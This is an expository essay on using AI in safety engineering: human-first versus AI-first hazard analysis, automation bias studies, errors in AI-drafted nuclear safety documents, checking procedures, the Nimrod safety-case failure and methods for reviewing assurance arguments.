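AI-first performs better once the AI's capability exceeds about 91%, so capability matters a great deal even in Siddique's own formulas. But with an AI at 90%, the reviewer adds less than one percentage point, which is a problem for accountability. The company gets a good list of hazards, but its analyst has contributed almost nothing to it. The National Society of Professional Engineers' definition of responsible charge rules out this arrangement.

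The formulas also leave out several things that could raise or lower the result. They assume that 30% of the effort yields 30% of the findings, although the first hours of a search usually turn up more than the last. In the example, this assumption lowers the score from 89% to 72%, which is most of the total drop. On the other hand, the formulas assume that the issues the AI missed are no harder to spot than the rest, which probably overestimates how many the reviewer would find. They also count a bruise and a death as one issue each, and they assume that a reviewer never deletes a real hazard from the AI's draft.

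### What experts do with an AI's answer

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which safety engineers analyse the same system under each arrangement. The closest studies are in medicine. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see advice from a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out their own answer. The doctors had an hour to complete up to six written cases, and graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps.

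Doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% when the AI's analysis came after their own, and 85% when it came first. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%). The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who got the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, which probably wasn't chance.

This seems to count against the idea that people should always go first. However, the formulas also favour AI-first when the AI is better at the task than the people, as GPT-4 was better than the doctors at these cases. With h = 0.75, a = 0.87 and the rest of Siddique's guesses unchanged, they give 88% for AI-first and 86% for human-first, compared with the measured 85% and 82%. Guessed parameters shouldn't be expected to match this closely, and a grader's score isn't a count of hazards, but the result does suggest that the formulas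 aren't absurd.

Other trials also find that AI helps on average, though less reliably than its performance alone would suggest. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that accuracy rose substantially whether doctors consulted the AI during or after their reasoning. In an earlier trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

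Averages like these are little help in understanding the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases a reviewer is there to catch. Accepting an automated answer despite evidence against it is called automation bias. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for this. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half were given unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half were given advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All of them could choose whether to consult it. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, so training people to be sceptical evidently isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

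In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right the first time switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. The experts also showed anchoring, meaning that their estimates moved towards the one they had been shown. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier one. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

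An older study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that experience offers limited protection against AI errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. A perfect start followed by so many errors is artificial, so these figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary practice.

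Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work. Accepting a row in a hazard table takes one click, while adding one means writing the cause, effect, control and rating.

All of these experiments concern wrong answers visible on the screen, whereas the missing low-flow row is an omission. Medical cases also usually have a correct diagnosis to find, while a hazard list has no natural end. Omissions are probably harder to catch, but these experiments don't show how much harder.

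### When the AI follows the engineer

Human-first work also has a weakness. The AI can anchor on the human's answer, which Siddique calls reverse anchoring. Everett and colleagues noticed this in their transcripts, even though they had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

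Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a doctor's list of diagnoses affects newer models, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they did without the list. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. More reasoning before answering reduced the drop in some model families but not in others. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models where they tried it.

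An engineer can avoid the problem more simply by running the AI twice, once with only the design files and once with the engineer's list. The list can't influence the first run, which takes a few minutes. This keeps the two analyses separate with only one engineer, and it removes most of the cost advantage of the human-first approach.

Lopez and colleagues also tried a safeguard that hazard analysts should be wary of copying. They ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of a doctor's potentially fatal advice from 32.1% to 5.3%. It works because bad advice often varies from run to run, but an AI's mentions of rare hazards may vary too. The filter would discard a hazard that appeared in only one of the 20 runs, even if the engineers had missed it.

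### How good AI hazard analyses are

Choosing an arrangement would be easier if someone knew the AI's hit rate, a. Most published results are for outdated models. Siddique cites one study in which 64% of the responses contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) reports weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini.

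A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines what would happen in each part of a process plant if there were, for example, more flow, less flow or none. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that only 19 to 37% of the scenarios that four models generated were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. For the pump, the equivalent would be telling the wearer to check the tube every hour when a better sensor would do more good.

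The best evidence on recent models comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed. All the cases concern one malfunction, unintended acceleration. The model must describe what could happen, then rate how often the driving situation arises, how bad the harm would be, and how easily the driver could avoid it. A lookup table in the ISO 26262 standard turns these ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

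The models mostly scored above 0.9 out of 1 on naming who was at risk, but only about 0.2 on matching the engineers' account of how the accident would unfold. Their best score on the safety level was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. A crude set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Some of these errors are dangerous. The models rated 14.9% of the cases that needed a safety level as QM, and 41.0% when prompted to write out their reasoning first. The written reasoning may reassure a reviewer even though the ratings are worse.

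The score of 0.2 may be too harsh. In one example, the engineers' reference describes a car on a downhill road colliding with a vehicle 33 metres ahead. Wu and colleagues fault the model for leaving out the slope and the distance, but the scenario they print gives only the distance. The ratings are harder to excuse, since two engineers who independently reviewed the cases agreed about 90% of the time.

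OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5.5, so these results are a poor guide to what the best AI can do now. They also don't provide the missing hit rate, because Wu and colleagues told the models what the malfunction was. The test therefore measures how well a model describes and rates a hazard it has been given, not whether it would have found that hazard itself.

### The pressure to save time

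Hazard analysis is slow. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a sufficiently comprehensive set of hazardous events in the car industry typically takes expert workshops and several rounds of review. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) describe an AI workflow that produces about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. They intend engineers to spend the saved effort on critical review. If engineers spent three minutes on each row, that review would take ten hours, and a manager who has seen the table produced in 20 minutes may not want to pay for that time.

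Siddique describes a "time compression ratchet". Management cuts an analysis from 40 hours to 24, the result looks as complete as before, so management cuts the time again. The missed hazards don't become apparent until someone gets hurt, perhaps years later. Rosbach and colleagues provide some evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. They set a time limit for half of the images, and on those the experts gave the AI's figure more weight. The experts did not switch from right to wrong more often under time pressure, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth.

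The paper suggests using the formulas to set a minimum review time. This works only when the AI is already good at finding issues. If it finds 83% of them, the reviewer needs about 33 of the original 40 hours to match an engineer working alone. If it finds 65%, as in the main example, the reviewer needs 160 hours, so the company might as well skip the AI draft.

Human-first review doesn't protect engineers from a short deadline either. Siddique acknowledges that time pressure affects this arrangement but leaves it out of the formula. If management cuts the engineer's time by 15% and ability falls in proportion, the 90% becomes 81%, which is worse than an engineer with full time and no AI. A company therefore has to set the time for the engineers' own search before anyone sees how quickly the AI works.

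### Choosing an arrangement for each task

Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity rather than for a whole project, which seems right. A practical test is whether anyone would notice if the AI left something out.

The AI can draft cross-references, formatting and templates, because there is a complete list to check them against and someone would usually notice a mistake. Tasks that only look clerical are more dangerous to delegate. If someone asks the AI to remove duplicate rows, it may treat "tube blocked" and "tube blocked at low flow" as duplicates, and merging them deletes the hazard that injures a child. The tool itself can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to AI-assisted safety tools and finds hazards such as a report being emailed while validation errors remain unresolved.

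Engineers and AI should look for hazards separately, because nobody would notice an omission. The engineers write their list before they see any AI output, the AI works from the design files without their list, and the lead analyst records a reason for every suggestion that the team rejects. The team can then use a second AI run to look for gaps in the merged list. The engineers' dated list also helps the chief engineer who has to sign the safety argument, because it shows that the engineers thought about the hazards before reading a draft.

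Engineers should also commit to their own ratings of severity and likelihood before seeing the AI's, because seeing a number strongly influences people's estimates and the models in *SAFARI* rated risk poorly. If the AI's rating differs, the team can discuss why.

AI-first hazard identification is defensible once a company has evidence that the AI finds at least as many hazards as its engineers do. The company could test this by giving the AI the original design files for an earlier pump and counting how many of the known hazards it finds. The known hazards would be those in the engineers' unpublished analysis, plus any discovered only through later complaints. The result will overstate how thorough both the AI and the engineers are, because nobody can count the hazards that remain undiscovered. The company should also check which hazards the AI missed. If the AI found 95% of the known hazards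 but missed the late alarm at low flow, the engineers should still go first.

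## Checking an AI draft against its sources

Even when engineers have found every hazard, a model that writes up their analysis can introduce errors that the analysis didn't contain. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), published by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, reports a detailed test of this. The researchers had an AI tool draft one chapter of a safety document for a reactor test facility.

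### A chapter for a test reactor

The facility, called DOME, is the containment building of an old experimental reactor. The laboratory converted it so that companies can test small reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. For the trial, the team assumed that DOME would hold a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The document was a preliminary documented safety analysis, which is roughly the US Department of Energy's counterpart to a safety case at the design stage. The chapter describes the plant and summarizes the argument that it is safe.

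The tool was a pre-release Microsoft product that used retrieval-augmented generation. The team gave it design descriptions of DOME and the reactor, engineering calculations, a hazard evaluation, a failure mode and effects analysis, and industry guidance on what the chapter should contain. They also connected it to a database of project requirements and wrote a prompt for each section.

The tool's agents all ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. An orchestrator divided up the task, a research agent searched the sources, a drafting agent wrote the text in several passes, and a review agent went over it.

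### What the draft got wrong

A containment building has to keep radioactive gas in after an accident, so DOME's design document limits its leak rate to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 pounds per square inch above atmospheric. The tool wrote 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. If a leak test measured 8,000, the building would pass the requirement in the draft even though it failed the real one.

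Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the whole chapter found features that belong to other reactors. The draft included boric acid control and an emergency core cooling system, both common in water-cooled plants, but the safety analysis for this gas-cooled reactor relies on neither. The draft also gave a power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what DOME can hold. These statements would be true of some reactor, so a reader who knows reactors in general but not this one could easily accept them.

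The draft also contained leftover instructions, first-person remarks and parts of the agents' conversation, because a turn limit had cut the agents off mid-discussion. These faults are embarrassing but fairly harmless, since any reader will spot them. The incorrect figure of 10,500 is harder to spot because it looks just like a correct one.

The analysts also complained that the chapter had few numbers and no tables. Some values didn't exist yet because the reactor was hypothetical. Others were in tables and figures, which the tool's search software, a 2022 model, couldn't read. The tool's check for consistency between sections was not working at the time.

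Sinha Roy and colleagues also tried different search settings on one section. When the tool accepted passages with only 20% relevance to the query, the draft included many plausible features, such as secondary control centres, that had no clear basis in the sources. At 100%, the draft stayed closer to the sources but omitted details such as the wind and snow loads. A company that adjusts its tool to prevent invented details may therefore get more omissions.

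Another setting produced the placeholder "[DETAIL: Dimensions to be confirmed from ECAR-7264]". A visible gap is much safer than an invented dimension, although Sinha Roy and colleagues count it as a drop in quality.

### Three models on one section

The team also gave two newer chatbots the prompt for the section on the plant's major structures. They scored all three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

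| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

Both chatbots gave the leak limit correctly. Sinha Roy and colleagues mainly blame GPT-4o for the tool's low score, but the chatbots differed from the tool in both the model and the software around it, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The government cloud that hosted the tool had scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 31 March 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any of the three. But a better model would still miss a value in a table that the search software couldn't read.

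The high scores may also be misleading. ChatGPT got full marks for factual correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Checking for false statements can't reveal an omission like that.

Claude's perfect score may be too generous. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote its description of the protection system as an example of good technical detail. Claude wrote that the system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, in which at least two of four independent channels must agree before the reactor shuts down, but it then described only three channels, A, B and C. A checker should ask why the fourth is missing. It may be housed elsewhere, or the design documents may contradict each other.

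### Where the 50% saving comes from

The analysts called the chapter incomplete but estimated that starting from it could save about half the time of writing by hand. Although nobody timed either method, Sinha Roy and colleagues later describe the saving as "demonstrated" and "validated through SME [subject matter expert] review".

The laboratory had planned a much stricter test. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a methodology paper with the same main title, set out steps that the case study mostly didn't follow:

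| Planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| Compare the draft, section by section, with DOME's approved safety analysis | The team used a newer template, so it had no matching document to compare |
| Have independent experts score the draft against a checklist | Analysts commented on the draft and estimated the saving |
| Have Energy Department staff conduct a mock regulatory review, which would decide whether the study had succeeded | The case study reports no such review |

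The methodology paper's abstract says that the laboratory's approach could cut drafting time and regulatory review by as much as 50%. The Department of Energy (2026) repeats this almost word for word in a March announcement and attributes it to a "recent study". But the methodology paper reports no results, and the case study didn't test regulatory review.

Vendors' figures are higher still. Microsoft says its permitting tools cut time-intensive permitting work at Aalo Atomics, a reactor company, by 92%, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft and Nvidia announce AI partnership to fast-track nuclear power plants*. That number is a poor basis for a schedule without an independent measurement that includes time spent checking.

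### A 208-page document in one day

The same Energy Department announcement describes a trial of Gordian, an AI tool made by Everstar. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis for the hypothetical gas-cooled reactor into part of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States. It generated 208 pages in one day, work that the department says typically takes a team of people four to six weeks.

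Gordian also retrieves passages from source documents and cites them. Experts wrote instructions for each step, including a rule that the tool must cite a source for what it writes, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert then reviewed the result and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that others will go on to correct. (Everstar mentions "expert reviewers", but the department describes only one.)

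The tool had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a reactor normally runs with its coolant at 700 to 750 °C, and the analysis shows the fuel stays intact up to 900 °C. If the draft gives 900 as the top of the operating range, operators who follow it could run the reactor with no safety margin. The number is in the source with the correct unit, so searching the source for "900" would appear to confirm the draft.

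A department spokesperson said that gaps in the document reflected incomplete inputs and were "not a failure of the tool". That is fair if Gordian marks every gap. The department reports that Gordian identified missing information, but this doesn't show that it identified all of it.

One expert's approval is evidence that the draft is a usable start, but it doesn't show how many errors the expert missed. A second expert, working separately, would have made a rough estimate possible. If the first expert finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found, then the second caught half of the first one's errors. If the second expert caught half of all the errors, the draft contains about 20. Together the two found 16, so about 4 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both experts tend to miss errors that are hard to see.

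### Whether licensing is paperwork

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects to using AI to draft nuclear licensing documents at all. Its *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the main purpose of licensing is to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. The documents record that understanding, so generating them without doing the analysis defeats the purpose. The institute also expects subtle errors in AI-generated text that reviewers will tend to trust because it is convincing. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in this work.

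Developers reply that people stay in charge. Idaho's tool automates a slow process and does not replace human evaluation, according to Nextgov's *Idaho National Lab teams up with Microsoft to improve nuclear permitting reviews* (2025). "This technology is designed for human refinement," says Microsoft's Nelli Babayan, quoted by Dougherty (2025) in *Microsoft and Idaho National Lab Partner to Use AI for Faster Nuclear*. The American Public Power Association says preparing the reports means compiling safety data and language, which takes developers a lot of time and money. The NRC's review of one small reactor design, by NuScale, took over 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages, according to the Idaho methodology paper.

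Which side is right depends on whether the analysis exists before drafting starts. The institute's objection has less force against Gordian, which mostly rearranged an analysis that experts had already written. It has more force against the Idaho trial, where the people running the tool were not nuclear safety specialists. Sinha Roy and colleagues present this as an advantage because the trial saved time without using specialists. But if nobody who understands the reactor directs the drafting, nobody considers whether the text is true until "human refinement".

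Some of the institute's evidence is weaker than its main argument. The institute cites a test of factual questions on which GPT-4o and a Claude model both scored below 50%, but those models answered from memory, while Gordian and the Idaho tool could look things up. It also contrasts such scores with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the share of correct sentences in a document is a different quantity from the share of times a valve opens.

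The institute also predicts that careful checking would take longer than writing the document without AI. It cites a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, but they were using tools from early 2025. A rough estimate suggests that the prediction is wrong for documents like Everstar's. If each of the 208 pages has about ten checkable statements, one person spending three minutes on each could check all of the roughly 2,000 statements in about 100 hours. Without AI, a team of three writing for four to six weeks would spend 480 to 720 hours. Finding omissions and correcting errors would add to the 100 hours, and a statement that depends on a long calculation could take a day to check, but AI could still save a substantial amount of time.

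### A checking procedure

Applicants can't count on the NRC to find what they miss, particularly now that it uses AI to shorten its own reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The errors at Idaho and in the Everstar trial suggest the following procedure.

1. Freeze the draft and record which revision of each source it should use. If someone regenerates a section, check that section again. As fissionstack points out in *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a regulator may ask whether the tool's configuration has changed since it generated the document.
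2. List every safety-relevant number, unit, citation and design feature. Software can make the list, but someone should compare a few pages by hand to see whether it skips anything.
3. Find each number in its source. Check the unit, what the number measures and the conditions under which it applies. Writing 5,500 cubic centimetres per minute instead of per second would change DOME's leak limit sixtyfold without changing a digit. A safety limit must also still be a limit in the draft.
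4. Open every citation. The document must exist, be the right revision and support the statement at the place cited. An invented report number fails immediately, but a real report that says something slightly different is harder to catch. Claude's citations gave section numbers, which makes this step much quicker than a reference to a whole report.
5. Compare each design feature with the approved design. A reviewer who did this would find no boric acid control in the list of features that the safety analysis relies on.
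6. Search for omissions separately, by working from the sources to the draft. Take each required topic, safety system and known hazard, and find where the draft covers it. The protection system that ChatGPT left out would turn up here.
7. Take a random sample of the remaining statements and check those.

A document can pass all seven steps and still contain a bad argument, which needs a separate review.

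Companies can also prevent some errors by not letting the model retype important values. *SafeLLM* (2026) tests this approach on British clinical guidelines. The model picks the numbers of the relevant lines, so that the answer uses the source's own wording. This worked better than asking the model to copy the text, and it retained up to 95% of the relevant terms. With this method, 5,500 could not have turned into 10,500. But the model can still miss relevant terms or pick the wrong line, such as an operating range where the document needs a safety limit.

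### What a clean sample can show

If a checker randomly picks 300 of a document's 2,000 statements and finds no errors, the document could still contain a fairly large number of errors.

If a fraction p of the statements is wrong, each statement has a chance of 1 − p of being right. The chance that n randomly chosen statements are all right is about

(1 − p)^n

To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

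p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 300, p is 1%, or 20 wrong statements in 2,000. If the document really had 20 errors, a checker would still get a clean sample about one time in 20. (The exact limit is slightly lower, about 18, because the checker has read a sizeable part of the document.)

The rule assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. If the checker notices only 70%, the 300 statements count as 210, and the limit rises to 1.4%, or about 29 errors. A company can measure the share a checker notices by planting known errors in a copy of the draft and counting how many the checker finds. The planted errors should resemble the errors the model makes, such as a correct number with the wrong meaning.

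The checker should sample individual statements from the whole document, because errors can cluster. A model that mistakes a small reactor for a large one, for example, may repeat the mistake throughout a section, and a checker who reads only 30 consecutive pages could miss that section entirely.

Even a perfect checker who reads only a random sample will probably miss a rare error. If one of the 2,000 statements is dangerously wrong, a sample of 300 has a 15% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the checker would need to read 1,900 statements. The procedure therefore requires checking every safety-relevant item and sampling only the rest.

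One error in a sample of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 32 in 2,000. The checker should correct the statement, work out how the error arose, search the whole document for others like it, and then draw a new sample. If a statement in the "rest" turns out to affect safety, the list from step 2 was incomplete, and someone needs to redo it.

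## Reviewing the argument

The conclusion of a safety case can be wrong even if every statement in it matches its source. Suppose the argument in the insulin pump's safety case is that the blockage alarm is adequate because the company has sold the previous model for ten years and has never received a report of a death from a blocked tube. A checker would find both facts in the company's records. But the new model may have a different sensor, and a doctor whose patient dies of very high blood sugar may not think to blame the pump.

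People reasoned in much the same way about a British military aircraft that later caught fire.

### "Safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a hot duct (executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Engineers had created this danger in stages, fitting one duct in about 1969, adding another in about 1979, and making the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

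The Nimrod had a safety case by 2006. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

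The Nimrod Review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real, but much of it predated changes to the aircraft and how it was used. The Nimrod had no permanent refuelling equipment for roughly the first 20 of those years, and from the late 1990s the RAF was using its ageing fleet more heavily.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, since H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both. For many of these hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

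QinetiQ sent someone it had not briefed properly to the critical meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, also signed off the reports without reading them carefully. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, with four months of work on the safety case left, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

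In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. Haddon-Cave also blamed the project team, which he said had "outsourced its thinking".

The safety case was also full of factual errors, so better fact-checking would have helped, but anyone who read the reports could have noticed the open hazards without it. The "Tolerable" rating is more worrying for a reviewer, because a hazard with a rating looks finished. To catch that mistake, someone had to ask what evidence supported the rating, and preferably ask the people who maintained the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

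Haddon-Cave considered many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases". Like John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at York, he thought a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe.

None of this was entirely new. A former railway inspector had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. After Nimrod, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). The British manual on military aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on the pitfalls, and ONR lists them in an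 appendix for its nuclear inspectors.

### Four flaws that fact-checking misses

Each of these invented examples from the pump's safety case uses only true statements.

- **Circular support.** The author claims that the alarm catches every blockage and cites ten years of records with no undetected blockage. The records come from the alarm's own log, which can't contain a blockage that the alarm missed.
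- **Evidence that does not bear on the claim.** The author claims that the alarm sounds in time overnight. The evidence is a set of clamped-tube tests at the speed of a mealtime dose, when pressure builds much faster.
- **Missing counter-evidence.** The author reports that all 40 alarms in a trial sounded in time and leaves out three complaints about late alarms.
- **Unstated assumption.** The author goes from "the alarm reaches 60 decibels" to "the wearer wakes up". This assumes that nobody takes out their hearing aids at night.

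The reasoning was circular too. The people producing the Nimrod's safety case had already assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", which was what the safety case was supposed to test.

Diagrams can make these flaws harder to see, and a language model can now produce a long, complex one in minutes. Kelly warned about safety cases in which a box reads "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and just refers the reader to the hazard log, where the picture is less clear-cut. Haddon-Cave recalls diagrams that were yards long, and thinks their complexity gives false comfort.

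### Testing a claim against its opposite

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the main hazards in assurance to be complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They developed Assurance 2.0, a method meant to make an argument easier to doubt.

In this method, the sub-claims must normally guarantee the claim above them. If the author argues that the pump is safe because each listed hazard has a control, the guarantee holds only if the list is complete. The author therefore has to add "the list is complete" as a separate claim and defend it.

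The method also separates what a test measured from what the author wants to conclude. The author has to justify the step from a measured claim, such as "The alarm sounded within eight minutes in 40 clamped-tube tests," to a useful claim, such as "The alarm sounds in time at home."

Evidence should also be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest is the logarithm of

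P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

where the top line is the chance of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and the bottom line is the chance of seeing it if C is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless.

We can apply the measure to the Nimrod's 30 years, using invented numbers. Let C be the claim that the fleet has no hidden fire hazard, and suppose that such a hazard would have a 1% chance each year of destroying an aircraft. Thirty years with no such fire are certain if C is true, and have a probability of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, if C is false. The ratio is 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35, so someone who was 50% sure of C beforehand should now be only about 57% sure.

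If the hazard had a 10% chance of destroying an aircraft each year, the probability of 30 years without a fire would be only 4%. The ratio would be about 24, and confidence should rise from 50% to 96%. A long safe record is therefore good evidence against frequent disasters but not against rare ones. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for the Nimrod's safety, because it assumes that the aircraft and its use never changed.

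Anyone may attach a defeater to any part of the argument, and the author must refute it or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so later reviewers can see that someone has already considered them. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Every branch of a finished argument must end in evidence, an assumption or an accepted risk. This rule would have stopped anyone from calling the Nimrod's safety case complete while 40% of the hazards were open, and simple software could have enforced it.

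The method's weak point is its standard for accepting a conclusion, which is that reviewers should be unable to think of any new information that would change their minds. Whether they meet this standard depends on who the reviewers are. People who believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway might have sincerely said they met it. The method gives doubts a place in the argument, but someone still has to think of them. The probabilities in the ratio are also judgements.

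### Looking for evidence that AI can help

Language models can keep generating objections to a safety argument, but it's less clear whether the objections are any good. Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, surveyed the research in May 2025 and found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments. Seven covered writing arguments, six covered proposing defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument), and four covered translation into formal notation, with some overlap. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the approach worked.

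Four studies tested the model's knowledge of notation. One test included questions on how many elements a goal structure has and whether a parent element can have several children. The answers are in online manuals, so a good score may only show that the model has learned their contents. Drawing a claim about an aircraft correctly also takes a very different ability from judging whether the claim is true.

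Six works checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. The models may have already seen these examples. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples were also small, came from academic papers, and lacked much of what real aviation standards require. It's also unclear whether the human answers were worth reproducing. Some researchers faulted a model for not producing the right number of defeaters, and Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number would be.

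Other studies compared models or prompts with each other. This helps someone choose a tool, but the best one may still be inadequate.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that there was no evidence that AI can review full safety arguments in any field. That was a fair description of the research, but the ability had not been tested, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that AI lacks it. They also suggest giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters, a much cheaper alternative that AI could be compared with.

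Their deeper objection is that "the thinking is the hard part" and nobody can automate it away. They think AI mostly saves typing, while making it more tempting to skimp on the thinking. This objection is persuasive if the aim is for engineers to understand their own system, because a model can't do that for them, but less so if the aim is to find flaws. If a model flags that every alarm test ran at mealtime speed, the company is better off, however the model produced that finding.

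Bloomfield expects the burden of proof to shift. He says engineers should justify using AI for now, but in future they may have to justify not using it. The shift will probably come sooner for using AI to criticize safety arguments than for using it to draft them. Once models reliably find flaws that human reviewers miss, a company that had an accident would struggle to explain why it had skipped a cheap AI check.

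His own trial gives some reason to wait. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to list defeaters for a report on a prototype reactor safety system. They found many sensible ones, but identified only the general class of the one he judged most important. He also warns that working through such lists can replace actual thinking, and calls the process "somewhat addictive".

### Four models review four assurance cases

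*LLMs as Judges* describes a November 2025 experiment that tested review directly. The researchers gave four models the text of four published assurance cases, which covered a car's lane management system, the part of a self-driving car that predicts how other vehicles will move, a hospital pump for pain relief, and a messaging server.

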